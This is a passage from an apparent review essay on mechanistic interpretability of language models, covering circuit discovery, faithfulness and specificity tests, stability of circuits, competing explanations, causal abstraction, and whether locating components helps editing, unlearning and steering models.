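Accurate scores are not enough to guarantee a good circuit. Mueller and colleagues patched every connection exactly in the cases where they had enough compute. Exact patching did very well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 or less for both versions of EAP-IG, which only estimate the effect of patching. On the planted circuit, exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28, which is worse than random.

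They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the failure. But they also point out a deeper limitation. Each patch tests one connection while all the others remain intact, whereas testing a circuit means replacing thousands at once.

The Taylor expansion shows what single tests leave out. To second order, the effect of replacing two components together is

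$$\Delta_{12} \approx \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \delta_1^{\mathsf T}H_{12}\,\delta_2$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the exact effects of replacing each one alone, and $H_{12}$ measures how changing one alters the output's sensitivity to the other. When $M = a_1a_2$ and both activations fall from 1 to 0, the separate effects are −1 each and add up to −2. The interaction term is $(-1)\times 1\times(-1) = 1$, so the joint effect is −1. Measuring $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ more precisely would not reveal the interaction, and the connections of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs.

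More accurate attribution scores usually lead to better circuits. When Zhang and Wang scored connections with their multi-step correction, the resulting circuits beat those from EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2 2B. The correction had reduced the error for important heads in that setting from 16.5% to 6.6%, but the circuits had a CPR of 2.1, compared with 3.3 for EAP-IG, and their CMD was no better. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that even if Guided-AP is accurate for individual components, a circuit built from them may not be faithful.

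Nikankin and colleagues found further evidence of this gap when they replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The new circuits had much higher total scores but were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are still inaccurate. That may be right, but even perfect scores for single connections might not solve the problem. In a model with backup heads, the value of a connection depends on which others are already in the circuit, and a fixed score for each connection cannot reflect that.

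## Whether a circuit that passes the tests is the model's mechanism

A circuit can be faithful and necessary and still be a poor account of how a model does a task. Removing most of a language model's MLP blocks would ruin its answers to almost any question, so a circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. A different circuit might also have passed the same tests. Experiments published since early 2025 have found both problems, although some of the numbers are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem.

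### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should also be consistent, with mostly the same components recurring across examples of a task, and specific, so that its components matter more for that task than for others. They tested five models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. For each model and task, they:

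1. scored every component on each of 1,000 examples, using EAP-IG and, separately, RelP,
2. kept the top 10% on each example as that example's circuit,
3. built the task's circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits,
4. set the outputs of the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

They did all this once with heads and whole MLP blocks as components, and once with single MLP neurons.

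Their measure of consistency, reuse, is the average share of an example's circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task's circuit $S$:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For specificity, they compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of the other tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, then

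$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \operatorname*{mean}_{B\neq A}\,\Delta_A^B$$

| Components | Method | Median reuse | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are stable, but under EAP-IG a researcher could remove the addition circuit to damage IOI and do nearly as well as with the IOI circuit. Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Removing one usually hurts its own task far more than the others, but it covers only a sliver of what the model uses on any single example. (IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.)

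The reuse figure for neurons depends partly on the threshold, since a neuron that appears in 40% of the examples counts as not recurring. Still, if each example's top 10% were random, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples, so the few that recur probably contribute to the task. Learned features do not solve the problem, since in Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

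Setting outputs to zero is a crude intervention, so Li and Subramani repeated the tests, replacing outputs with their averages over the contrast inputs. The gap for EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks rose only to 1.6 points.

### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP also disagree about which components belong in the circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

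$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 23 components, the first pair would share about 9 of them and the second about 17. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

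EAP-IG did better than RelP on the necessity test. Removing an EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. For RelP circuits, the average difference was 11%. However, EAP-IG circuits, unlike RelP circuits, hardly differ between tasks, and a method can do well on necessity by picking out the parts that the model needs for everything.

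### Are shared MLP blocks components or background conditions?

Most of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, counting attention heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 23. Under EAP-IG, more than 90% of the components in the model's circuits are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 21 of them must share at least 16, whatever the tasks are.

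In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One of the heads sent most of its attention to the start-of-text token, which heads often do when they have very little effect. The other two attended to relevant words on every task.

Every task seems to depend on these blocks in the way that reading depends on a beating heart. Li and Subramani suggest that they may store knowledge or put tokens into a form that later layers can use.

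The heart is an imperfect comparison for the high-scoring blocks on addition, because EAP-IG excludes anything that behaves the same way on the original and contrast inputs. Those blocks must therefore respond to a change in the numbers, which a pure background condition would not do.

The puzzle comes largely from treating a block as one thing. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and the neuron results suggest that different tasks depend on different ones. Craver's test also applies to a part's activities, so one block could belong to the mechanism for addition through one activity and to the mechanism for IOI through another. Whether the block is a component then depends on which activity is meant.

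A component shared across tasks is also not necessarily background. Li and Subramani cite earlier work on GPT-2 medium in which 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit also belonged to the circuit for a task about coloured objects. That work presents the overlap as a sign that the two tasks use a common algorithm. A general-purpose copying head, for example, would be a real component of both mechanisms.

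A better experiment would replace each block's output with its value on the paired contrast input. This would preserve more of what the two inputs share than an average over unrelated exam questions does. If removing another task's blocks then did much less damage, that would mean most of the damage in the original experiment came from losing background conditions.

One result suggests that even among heads and MLP blocks, some components are task-specific. Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing addition's exclusive components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

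Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, 2026) try to distinguish shared parts that do the same work across tasks from those that do different work. They write several paraphrases of each prompt, compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights, and keep the directions that recur across the paraphrases. They call an attention head universal only if it matters for many tasks and its directions agree across them. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, early attention heads were mostly universal, while later layers had parts that served narrower families of tasks. The sorting depends on thresholds and task families that the researchers supply, and a gradient does not establish what a head contributes. Still, comparing how two tasks use a part is a more useful test than counting how many tasks need it.

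### Separate neurons for separate kinds of thinking

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from much larger models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They asked whether models divide up their work as the human brain does, using 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task.

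Two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When the researchers replaced one task's top neurons with their values on contrast inputs, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Clustering the tasks using only their overlaps produced nearly the same four groups.

This sounds like the opposite of what Li and Subramani found, but the studies asked different questions.

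| | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, about 3 to 4 billion parameters | Six, 24 to 123 billion |
| Tasks | Six, mostly unrelated | 46, in four domains |
| Components | Heads and MLP blocks; neurons | Neurons |
| Selection | Top 10% on each example, then those in at least half | Top 0.1% for each task |
| Main replacement | Zero | Value on a contrast input |
| Comparison | A task's own circuit against other tasks' circuits | Tasks in one domain against tasks in other domains |

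Both studies find that unrelated tasks use mostly different neurons. In Li and Subramani's study, the only neuron circuits that clearly overlapped were those for the easy and hard ARC questions. They found the lack of specificity in circuits of heads and MLP blocks, which Han and colleagues did not compare. Han and colleagues also ranked neurons once for each task, so we can't tell from their overlaps whether the same neurons recur from one example to the next. Neurons that are specific to arithmetic on average may not explain well how the model adds a particular pair of numbers, such as 47 and 63.

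The tasks' top neurons also overlap more than the word "modular" suggests. Two related tasks with an overlap of 12.9% share a little under a quarter of their top neurons. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share many more neurons than expected by chance.

The groups might reflect vocabulary, since physical problems mention lakes and metals and social ones mention feelings. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between language and everything else. They take this to mean that the finer groups depend on being able to solve the problems. This control is not decisive, because GPT-2 may also represent the topics less richly, but neuron overlap still carried information about the domains after the researchers accounted for similarity between prompts. Han and colleagues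 make a good case that large models use different neurons for different kinds of problem, but they do not try to identify the algorithm those neurons carry out.

### When the less accurate circuit gets the better score

Everything so far assumes that a better circuit gets a better faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits on two scores, $F$ and $Q$. $F$ measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the whole model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. $Q$ is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the whole model on new prompts or, for one task, how often it gives the correct answer. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower $Q$ has the better $F$.

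They ran four discovery methods on GPT-style models doing IOI and three other well-studied tasks, and compared circuits that came from the same method. When activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit, the proportion of misranked pairs ranged from 13.2% for a method that trains a mask over connections to 24.4% for EAP-IG.

Computing the yardstick $Q$ also requires running the circuit by itself, with activations from other prompts in place of everything outside it, so $Q$ cannot directly show which circuit the intact model uses. In the main comparison, $F$ and $Q$ even use the same kind of replacement, though they differ in the prompts and in what counts as a match.

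$F$ and $Q$ can rank two circuits in opposite orders, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. Circuit A gives them 49% and 51%, and circuit B gives them 95% and 5%. A is much closer to the model, with a KL divergence of about 0.007 against 0.69, but only B gives the model's answer, "Mary". A therefore scores better on $F$ and B on $Q$, and it is far from clear that B is the better account of the model.

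The losses from misranking were also small. In a test with 100 prompts, the circuit with the better $F$ in a misranked pair matched the model's answers only 1 to 2 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit.

The results for other replacements are harder to explain away. Replacing activations with zeros misranked the four methods' circuits 38% to 44% of the time, not much better than chance. Geng and colleagues also studied small models trained to contain a known circuit, and made rival circuits by swapping some of its connections for others. In one of these models, zero replacement misranked 72% of the comparisons with the known circuit, and the circuits it ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often. Using activations from other prompts misranked only about 1%. This is a strong reason to avoid choosing between circuits by setting everything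 else to zero.

Geng and colleagues blame the misranking on what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 cases, they found that restoring a certain set of connections reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

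The 96 cases show that the wrong preference can depend on a few outside signals. They are weaker evidence about how often context distortion is the main cause, because the researchers selected the pairs in advance and tried up to 50 restorations for each. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If the search made those rankings wrong just as often, it would mean that the rankings are easy to disturb.

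Geng and colleagues suggest that some of the restored signals support a computation without performing it, which would make them background conditions rather than components. Faithfulness tests usually remove both at once, so a circuit might score badly either because it lacks part of the mechanism or because the test removed conditions that the mechanism needs.

Some very poor scores arise because faithfulness is a ratio, which can become very large when the model barely responds to the contrast. If the model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.2, the faithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.19. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the most extreme scores on single sentences mostly came from such cases.

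### Circuits that change with the data

If a circuit is the model's mechanism, a new sample of sentences should yield roughly the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with the bootstrap, which draws many new datasets from the original one, repeating some examples and leaving out others. They ran EAP-IG on 100 such datasets for each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Pairs of circuits for the same task and model had an average overlap of 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

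Part of this variation is real. Under exact patching in GPT-2 small, a typical connection's effect varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. If researchers average these effects over a limited sample and then apply a cut-off, small changes in score will produce different circuits.

The settings mattered even more. In the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, some ways of estimating and combining the scores gave circuits that overlapped the typical circuit by less than 0.1.

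These results are alarming for anyone who reports one circuit from one run, but they do not show that good circuits are unstable. The bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the whole model 44% of the time on average. On IOI, the circuits in the comparison of settings had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Such circuits would have failed an ordinary faithfulness test, and they have so few connections that swapping two or three greatly changes the overlap. The useful experiment would measure stability only among circuits that match the model well.

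Wu and colleagues show that a better scoring formula reduces the variation. They replaced the formula in EAP-IG with conductance and proved that, where several branches add up, conductance always ranks them by the size of the effect of patching them, while EAP-IG's formula can get the order wrong. Across four samples of 1,000 sentences, conductance's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's.

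Rewording a task can change the circuit that is found. In GPT-2 small, sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group had almost nothing in common with those from the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that a task people can phrase in endless ways may have no single circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed the circuits much less, with an average overlap of 0.80, but they did not paraphrase the agreement task, which is Wu and colleagues' clearest example. The effect of rewording may depend on the task.

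Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. This would help researchers discover that what people call one task is two for the model. But every circuit would then be consistent across its task by definition, so researchers would need some independent way to predict which circuit a new sentence will engage.

### Many explanations of one small network

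More data and better scores cannot help if several explanations fit a network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as

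$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

The researchers tried both common ways of explaining a network. They first listed every possible circuit, ran each one alone, and looked for ways to label its neurons with logical operations. In one network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels each. They then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables under intervention, as in causal abstraction. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different matches.

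Two different labels can fit every observation of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. If a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If the cut-off is 1.5, it computes "and".

That example also suggests a reply. The neuron counts how many inputs are on, and "or" and "and" are two partial descriptions of the count. They conflict only because the researchers required every variable to be true or false. Many of the 85 circuits are probably not real alternatives either, since a circuit only had to work on its own to be included. A circuit with one superfluous connection counts as a separate explanation, even though it would fail a test of minimality.

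The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed interventions. The problem also grew with network size, with the median number of matches rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. Large language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they might be more constrained than a network that learns only XOR. Nobody has shown this, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

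### Mappings that do the computing

Causal abstraction was supposed to be the stricter test, because it requires each part of the network to play a definite role in an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this requirement is empty if researchers may use any mapping they like between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it:

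- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can,
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer,
- each layer has some activations that would lead to any given output,
- the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps to fit in order,
- the network gives the right answers.

In the proof, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variable from it. After the researcher changes that variable's value, the mapping can produce activations that make the later layers output the answer the algorithm would give with the new value. The network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce the answer.

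This also works in practice. The researchers tried to match Pythia models to a simple IOI algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order "Mary, John, Mary" or "Mary, John, John". With a flexible non-linear mapping, models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of paired interventions. These models have no mechanism for IOI, so a perfect match with this kind of mapping is not evidence that a model has one.

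The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. These mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so they distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that has not. But there is growing evidence that models store some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also appear to find the variable a researcher is looking for by using features that have no causal connection to it. In one test with a somewhat more flexible mapping, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the mapping is still worthwhile because it reduces this problem, but it doesn't eliminate it.

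A sensible compromise is to report how complicated the mapping has to be. As the largest Pythia model in the test learned IOI, simpler and simpler mappings became good enough. Running the same search on a copy with random weights gives a baseline. If the trained model and the random copy need equally complicated mappings, the match is no evidence of what the model learned.

**Testing on new inputs.** The theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, so the mapping might amount to memorising the examples. A mapping that fails on new sentences is suspect. But the random models got their perfect scores on held-out sentences of the same kind, so new sentences from the same template are too easy a test. Tests with new templates, unusual names or a different number of people would be harder to pass by accident. For example, Wang and colleagues predicted that an extra mention of "Mary" would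 cause GPT-2 small to make errors. This was a good test because the prediction followed from the proposed mechanism and concerned sentences unlike the ones they started with.

### Agreement between methods, and living with several explanations

Another reply is to trust an explanation when different methods lead to it. Schuster and Boge (2025) defend this idea in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, but they add that each method should first give consistent results on its own across relevantly similar cases, because methods can agree and all be wrong. EAP-IG does not clearly meet that condition, at least with the small circuits in the bootstrap study.

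Agreement between methods is also stronger evidence when the methods differ more. EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients and share many errors, so their agreement adds little. EAP-IG and RelP differ more, and they often disagree. The IOI name movers have better support because the evidence comes from patching, where the heads attend and what their weights would copy. A mistake in one of these would be unlikely to recur in the others.

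Some philosophers would give up the demand for a single explanation. Schuster and Boge hold that one phenomenon can have several good explanations for different purposes, and Williams and colleagues similarly reject the idea of one true decomposition. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also takes this option seriously, noting that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

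It is easy to accept more than one explanation when they answer different questions, as a circuit of heads and a circuit of neurons may. It is much harder when two circuits are supposed to explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but predict different results from the same intervention. At least one of them is then wrong, and researchers can run the intervention to find out which. If no intervention could distinguish two circuits, as may be true of some of the 159 matches in the XOR network, it is hard to say what it would mean for only one to be the mechanism.

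## Whether locating components helps people understand and change models

Much of the argument for studying mechanisms is that people could use the results. Kästner and Crook argue that knowing how a system's components work together lets experts predict its behaviour in new situations and control it through targeted changes. Tests of control have given mixed results, and few studies have directly tested whether the explanations help anyone predict what a model will do.

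### The apple labelled "phone"

Kästner and Crook's main example of prediction is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that researchers could not have predicted this from ordinary reliability testing.

A heatmap would correctly mark the label as the important part of the picture, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words for it. Later layers may therefore receive much the same input from a label reading "phone" as from a picture of a phone.

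Anyone who saw the label highlighted in the heatmap would probably guess that a label reading "piano" would work too, so a critic could argue that the heatmap and common sense are enough. Knowing which neurons are involved supports a broader prediction, that writing on a shirt or a screen should have a similar effect. It doesn't fully explain why the label determines the classification, because the apple should activate neurons of its own. To explain that, researchers would have to measure how much each group of neurons contributes to the classification.

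Kästner and Crook imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans airport bags for weapons. Nobody can test every bag, so they want developers to know how the system reaches its answers as well as how often it is right. This is a good argument for studying both. But CLIP is one striking case, and it doesn't show how often mechanistic research finds a weakness that ordinary testing would have missed.

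### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Control over a model is easier to measure than understanding of it. If a model stores a fact in particular weights, the obvious way to change the fact is to edit those weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. Causal tracing then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

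Next, they used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer, the score for an edit is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Edits did not work better in the layers where tracing located the fact, though one would expect them to. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

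These figures slightly exaggerate the point. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

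Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows where a model carries a fact in normal use, while editing requires a place where a change can override that fact. These places can easily differ because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose an early MLP block adds 3 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris", and a later block adds nothing. Ablating the early block removes the model's preference for "Seattle", and ablating the later one has no effect. But editing the later block to add −6 makes the model prefer "Paris" by 3, even though that block played no part in the original answer.

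This defence of tracing seems right, so the editing results do not refute the tracing results. But it also weakens the practical case for locating components, since someone who always edits layer 6 would gain almost nothing by tracing each fact first. Tracing has been somewhat useful at a coarser level. It drew attention to the MLP layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

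### When random heads work just as well

Researchers also take a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right component. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this inference can be badly wrong.

The study built on an earlier method for making Alpaca-7B, a version of the language model Llama, more truthful. The method selects the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best allow a simple classifier to separate true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. This made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, which initially suggested that the choice of heads mattered.

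Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as an edit that could use any of the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were just as effective, and none of those five was good at separating true answers from false ones.

The fixed vectors made the selected heads look special partly because the researchers computed the vectors from the same activations they had used to select the heads. A trained edit can add new information to the residual stream at many points, such as the later MLP block in the Seattle example. Activation patching has less of this problem because it inserts only values that the component takes on some other input. Patching is therefore better evidence of what a component normally does, but it is less useful for changing the model.

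### Editing the stage that looks up the fact

Knowing what components do may help more than knowing how strongly they affect the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, they changed the sport that a model associated with 16 or 64 athletes.

Causal tracing and attribution patching select components by their effect on the model's answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for where the model retrieves an athlete's sport. They trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, then selected the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. These layers add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete, and later components extract it for the answer.

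The researchers allowed each way of selecting components to change the same number of weights, and compared them with updating random components, all the MLP blocks or the whole model. Selecting by effect on the output often did no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes did worse. Editing the lookup layers had fewer side effects and was more robust in two tests:

- **Multiple choice.** The model was less likely to give the old answer when the question came in a new format.
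- **Relearning.** When the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts, it was less likely to recover the other half.

This is likely because many components with a large effect on the answer only extract the fact. Changing them leaves the fact in the residual stream, where a different prompt may still elicit it. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the new answer appeared, which would not show whether the old fact remained.

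Guo and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones, so their work is some of the best evidence that mechanistic research improves control over models. It also supports the distinction between scoring a component highly and knowing what it does. Attribution patching found components that mattered, but the researchers had to know which stage of the process those components belonged to before they could choose where to edit.

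Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so it is difficult to test whether a method has found the right location. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using an attribution method to define that location would be circular, because the test would then measure only agreement with that method. It instead uses a test model in which researchers fix the storage location before training on the facts, much as Mueller and colleagues planted a circuit for IOI.

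Finding the right location may not be enough either. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same. All three algorithms removed unwanted knowledge with less damage from models that kept it more separate from the rest. If a model uses the same MLP blocks for many tasks, as Li and Subramani found, someone could locate a fact perfectly and still be unable to remove it cleanly.

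### Removing a bias and switching off a language

Removing components can work well when they are specific. In the 2024 paper on sparse feature circuits, researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The researchers scored the learned features that influenced the classifier, inspected the important ones and removed those that seemed to concern gender. This raised the classifier's accuracy on gender-balanced biographies from about 62% to 88%. Removing random features made no difference. A person had to decide which features were irrelevant, and understandable features help with that decision.

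Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tried to find the neurons that Llama-2 7B needs for a particular language. They used relevance propagation to score each MLP neuron on many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. For each neuron and language they then calculated the kurtosis of its relevance $R$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a neuron's relevance is usually close to its mean but occasionally far from it. They selected neurons with a high kurtosis in one language compared with the others, set their outputs to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice exam in each language. The table gives the percentage of right answers. Each random set had as many neurons as the selected set for that language.

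| Neurons set to zero | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Selected for English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Selected for Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random (English set) | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random (Chinese set) | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random (Vietnamese set) | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

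Le and Li also tested neurons selected by how often they activate in a language. Removing these neurons changed the score in that language by about a point or less, so relevance is better than activation at finding neurons that matter.

It is less clear that the neurons are specific to a language. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 15 points and the English score by 11. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Removing the English neurons eliminated about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English and three quarters of it in Vietnamese.

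Le and Li's own measure combines the size of the damage with how well it targets one language. The second part is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the drop in the intended language and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the largest drop in any other. A value of 0.5 means that another language suffered just as much. The English neurons score 0.55 and the random neurons of the same number score 0.53, so the method found neurons that do more damage without aiming it much better. For Vietnamese the figures are 0.58 and 0.38, which is a real improvement.

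Removing the Chinese neurons damaged the model's Chinese less than removing random neurons did, although Le and Li write that their method consistently beat the random baseline. But on open-ended questions, where another model scored the answers out of ten, removing the Chinese neurons did more damage. It lowered the Chinese score from 2.4 to 1.5, while removing random neurons lowered it to 2.2.

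The most encouraging result came from the chat version of the model. Removing the Vietnamese neurons that Le and Li had found in the original version lowered its Vietnamese exam score by 12 points and its English score by only 3, but the test had no random baseline.

### Forcing a model to answer in Chinese

A component that a behaviour needs may not be able to produce the behaviour alone. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, looked for small sets of components that can. They worked with Gemma-2 2B and with attribution graphs, whose units are transcoder features, though they call them neurons. For each prompt, their method works as follows:

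1. Make slightly altered copies of the prompt, build an attribution graph for each, and rank the units by their average contribution to the answer.
2. Go down the ranking and hold each unit at a high value. Keep it only if this makes the model's original answer survive more of the alterations.
3. Stop when the answer survives at least 90% of them, then drop any unit that turns out to be unnecessary.

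The new method uses attribution only to order its search, and uses interventions to choose which units to keep. On a test of film-review sentiment, holding an average of 1.5 of these units fixed preserved the model's answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% for the three units with the highest attribution scores. The comparison favours the new method because it searches for roughly what the test measures.

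Yu and colleagues ran a better test by checking whether the units could produce new behavior. They used four Chinese prompts to find units that make the model write Chinese, then held those units fixed while it completed English prompts.

| Method | Completions in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Units found by the search | 89.4% |
| Prompting the model to use Chinese | 60.4% |
| Five units with the highest attribution scores | 14.8% |

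Few studies of this kind compare an intervention with prompting the model with an instruction, so the middle row is especially useful. Prompting is still a weak baseline here, because Gemma-2 2B is small and a stronger model would probably follow the instruction more often. The forced completions also seemed more fluent than the prompted ones, but the fluency scores for prompting varied so much that the difference is uncertain.

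The 14.8% figure is not an entirely fair measure of attribution graphs. A graph explains why the model chose a particular next word, so its highest-scoring units may relate to that word and have little to do with the language. Even so, the result suggests that the highest-scoring units are not necessarily the ones that can be used to control the model.

The search found units that are useful for control, but it did not establish whether the model uses them to choose a language. In the main tests, Yu and colleagues held each unit at 6.5 times the highest activation they had recorded for it. At that strength, a unit might force an answer that it has little to do with in normal use, as happened with the trained edits to random heads.

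### What a genomics network has learned

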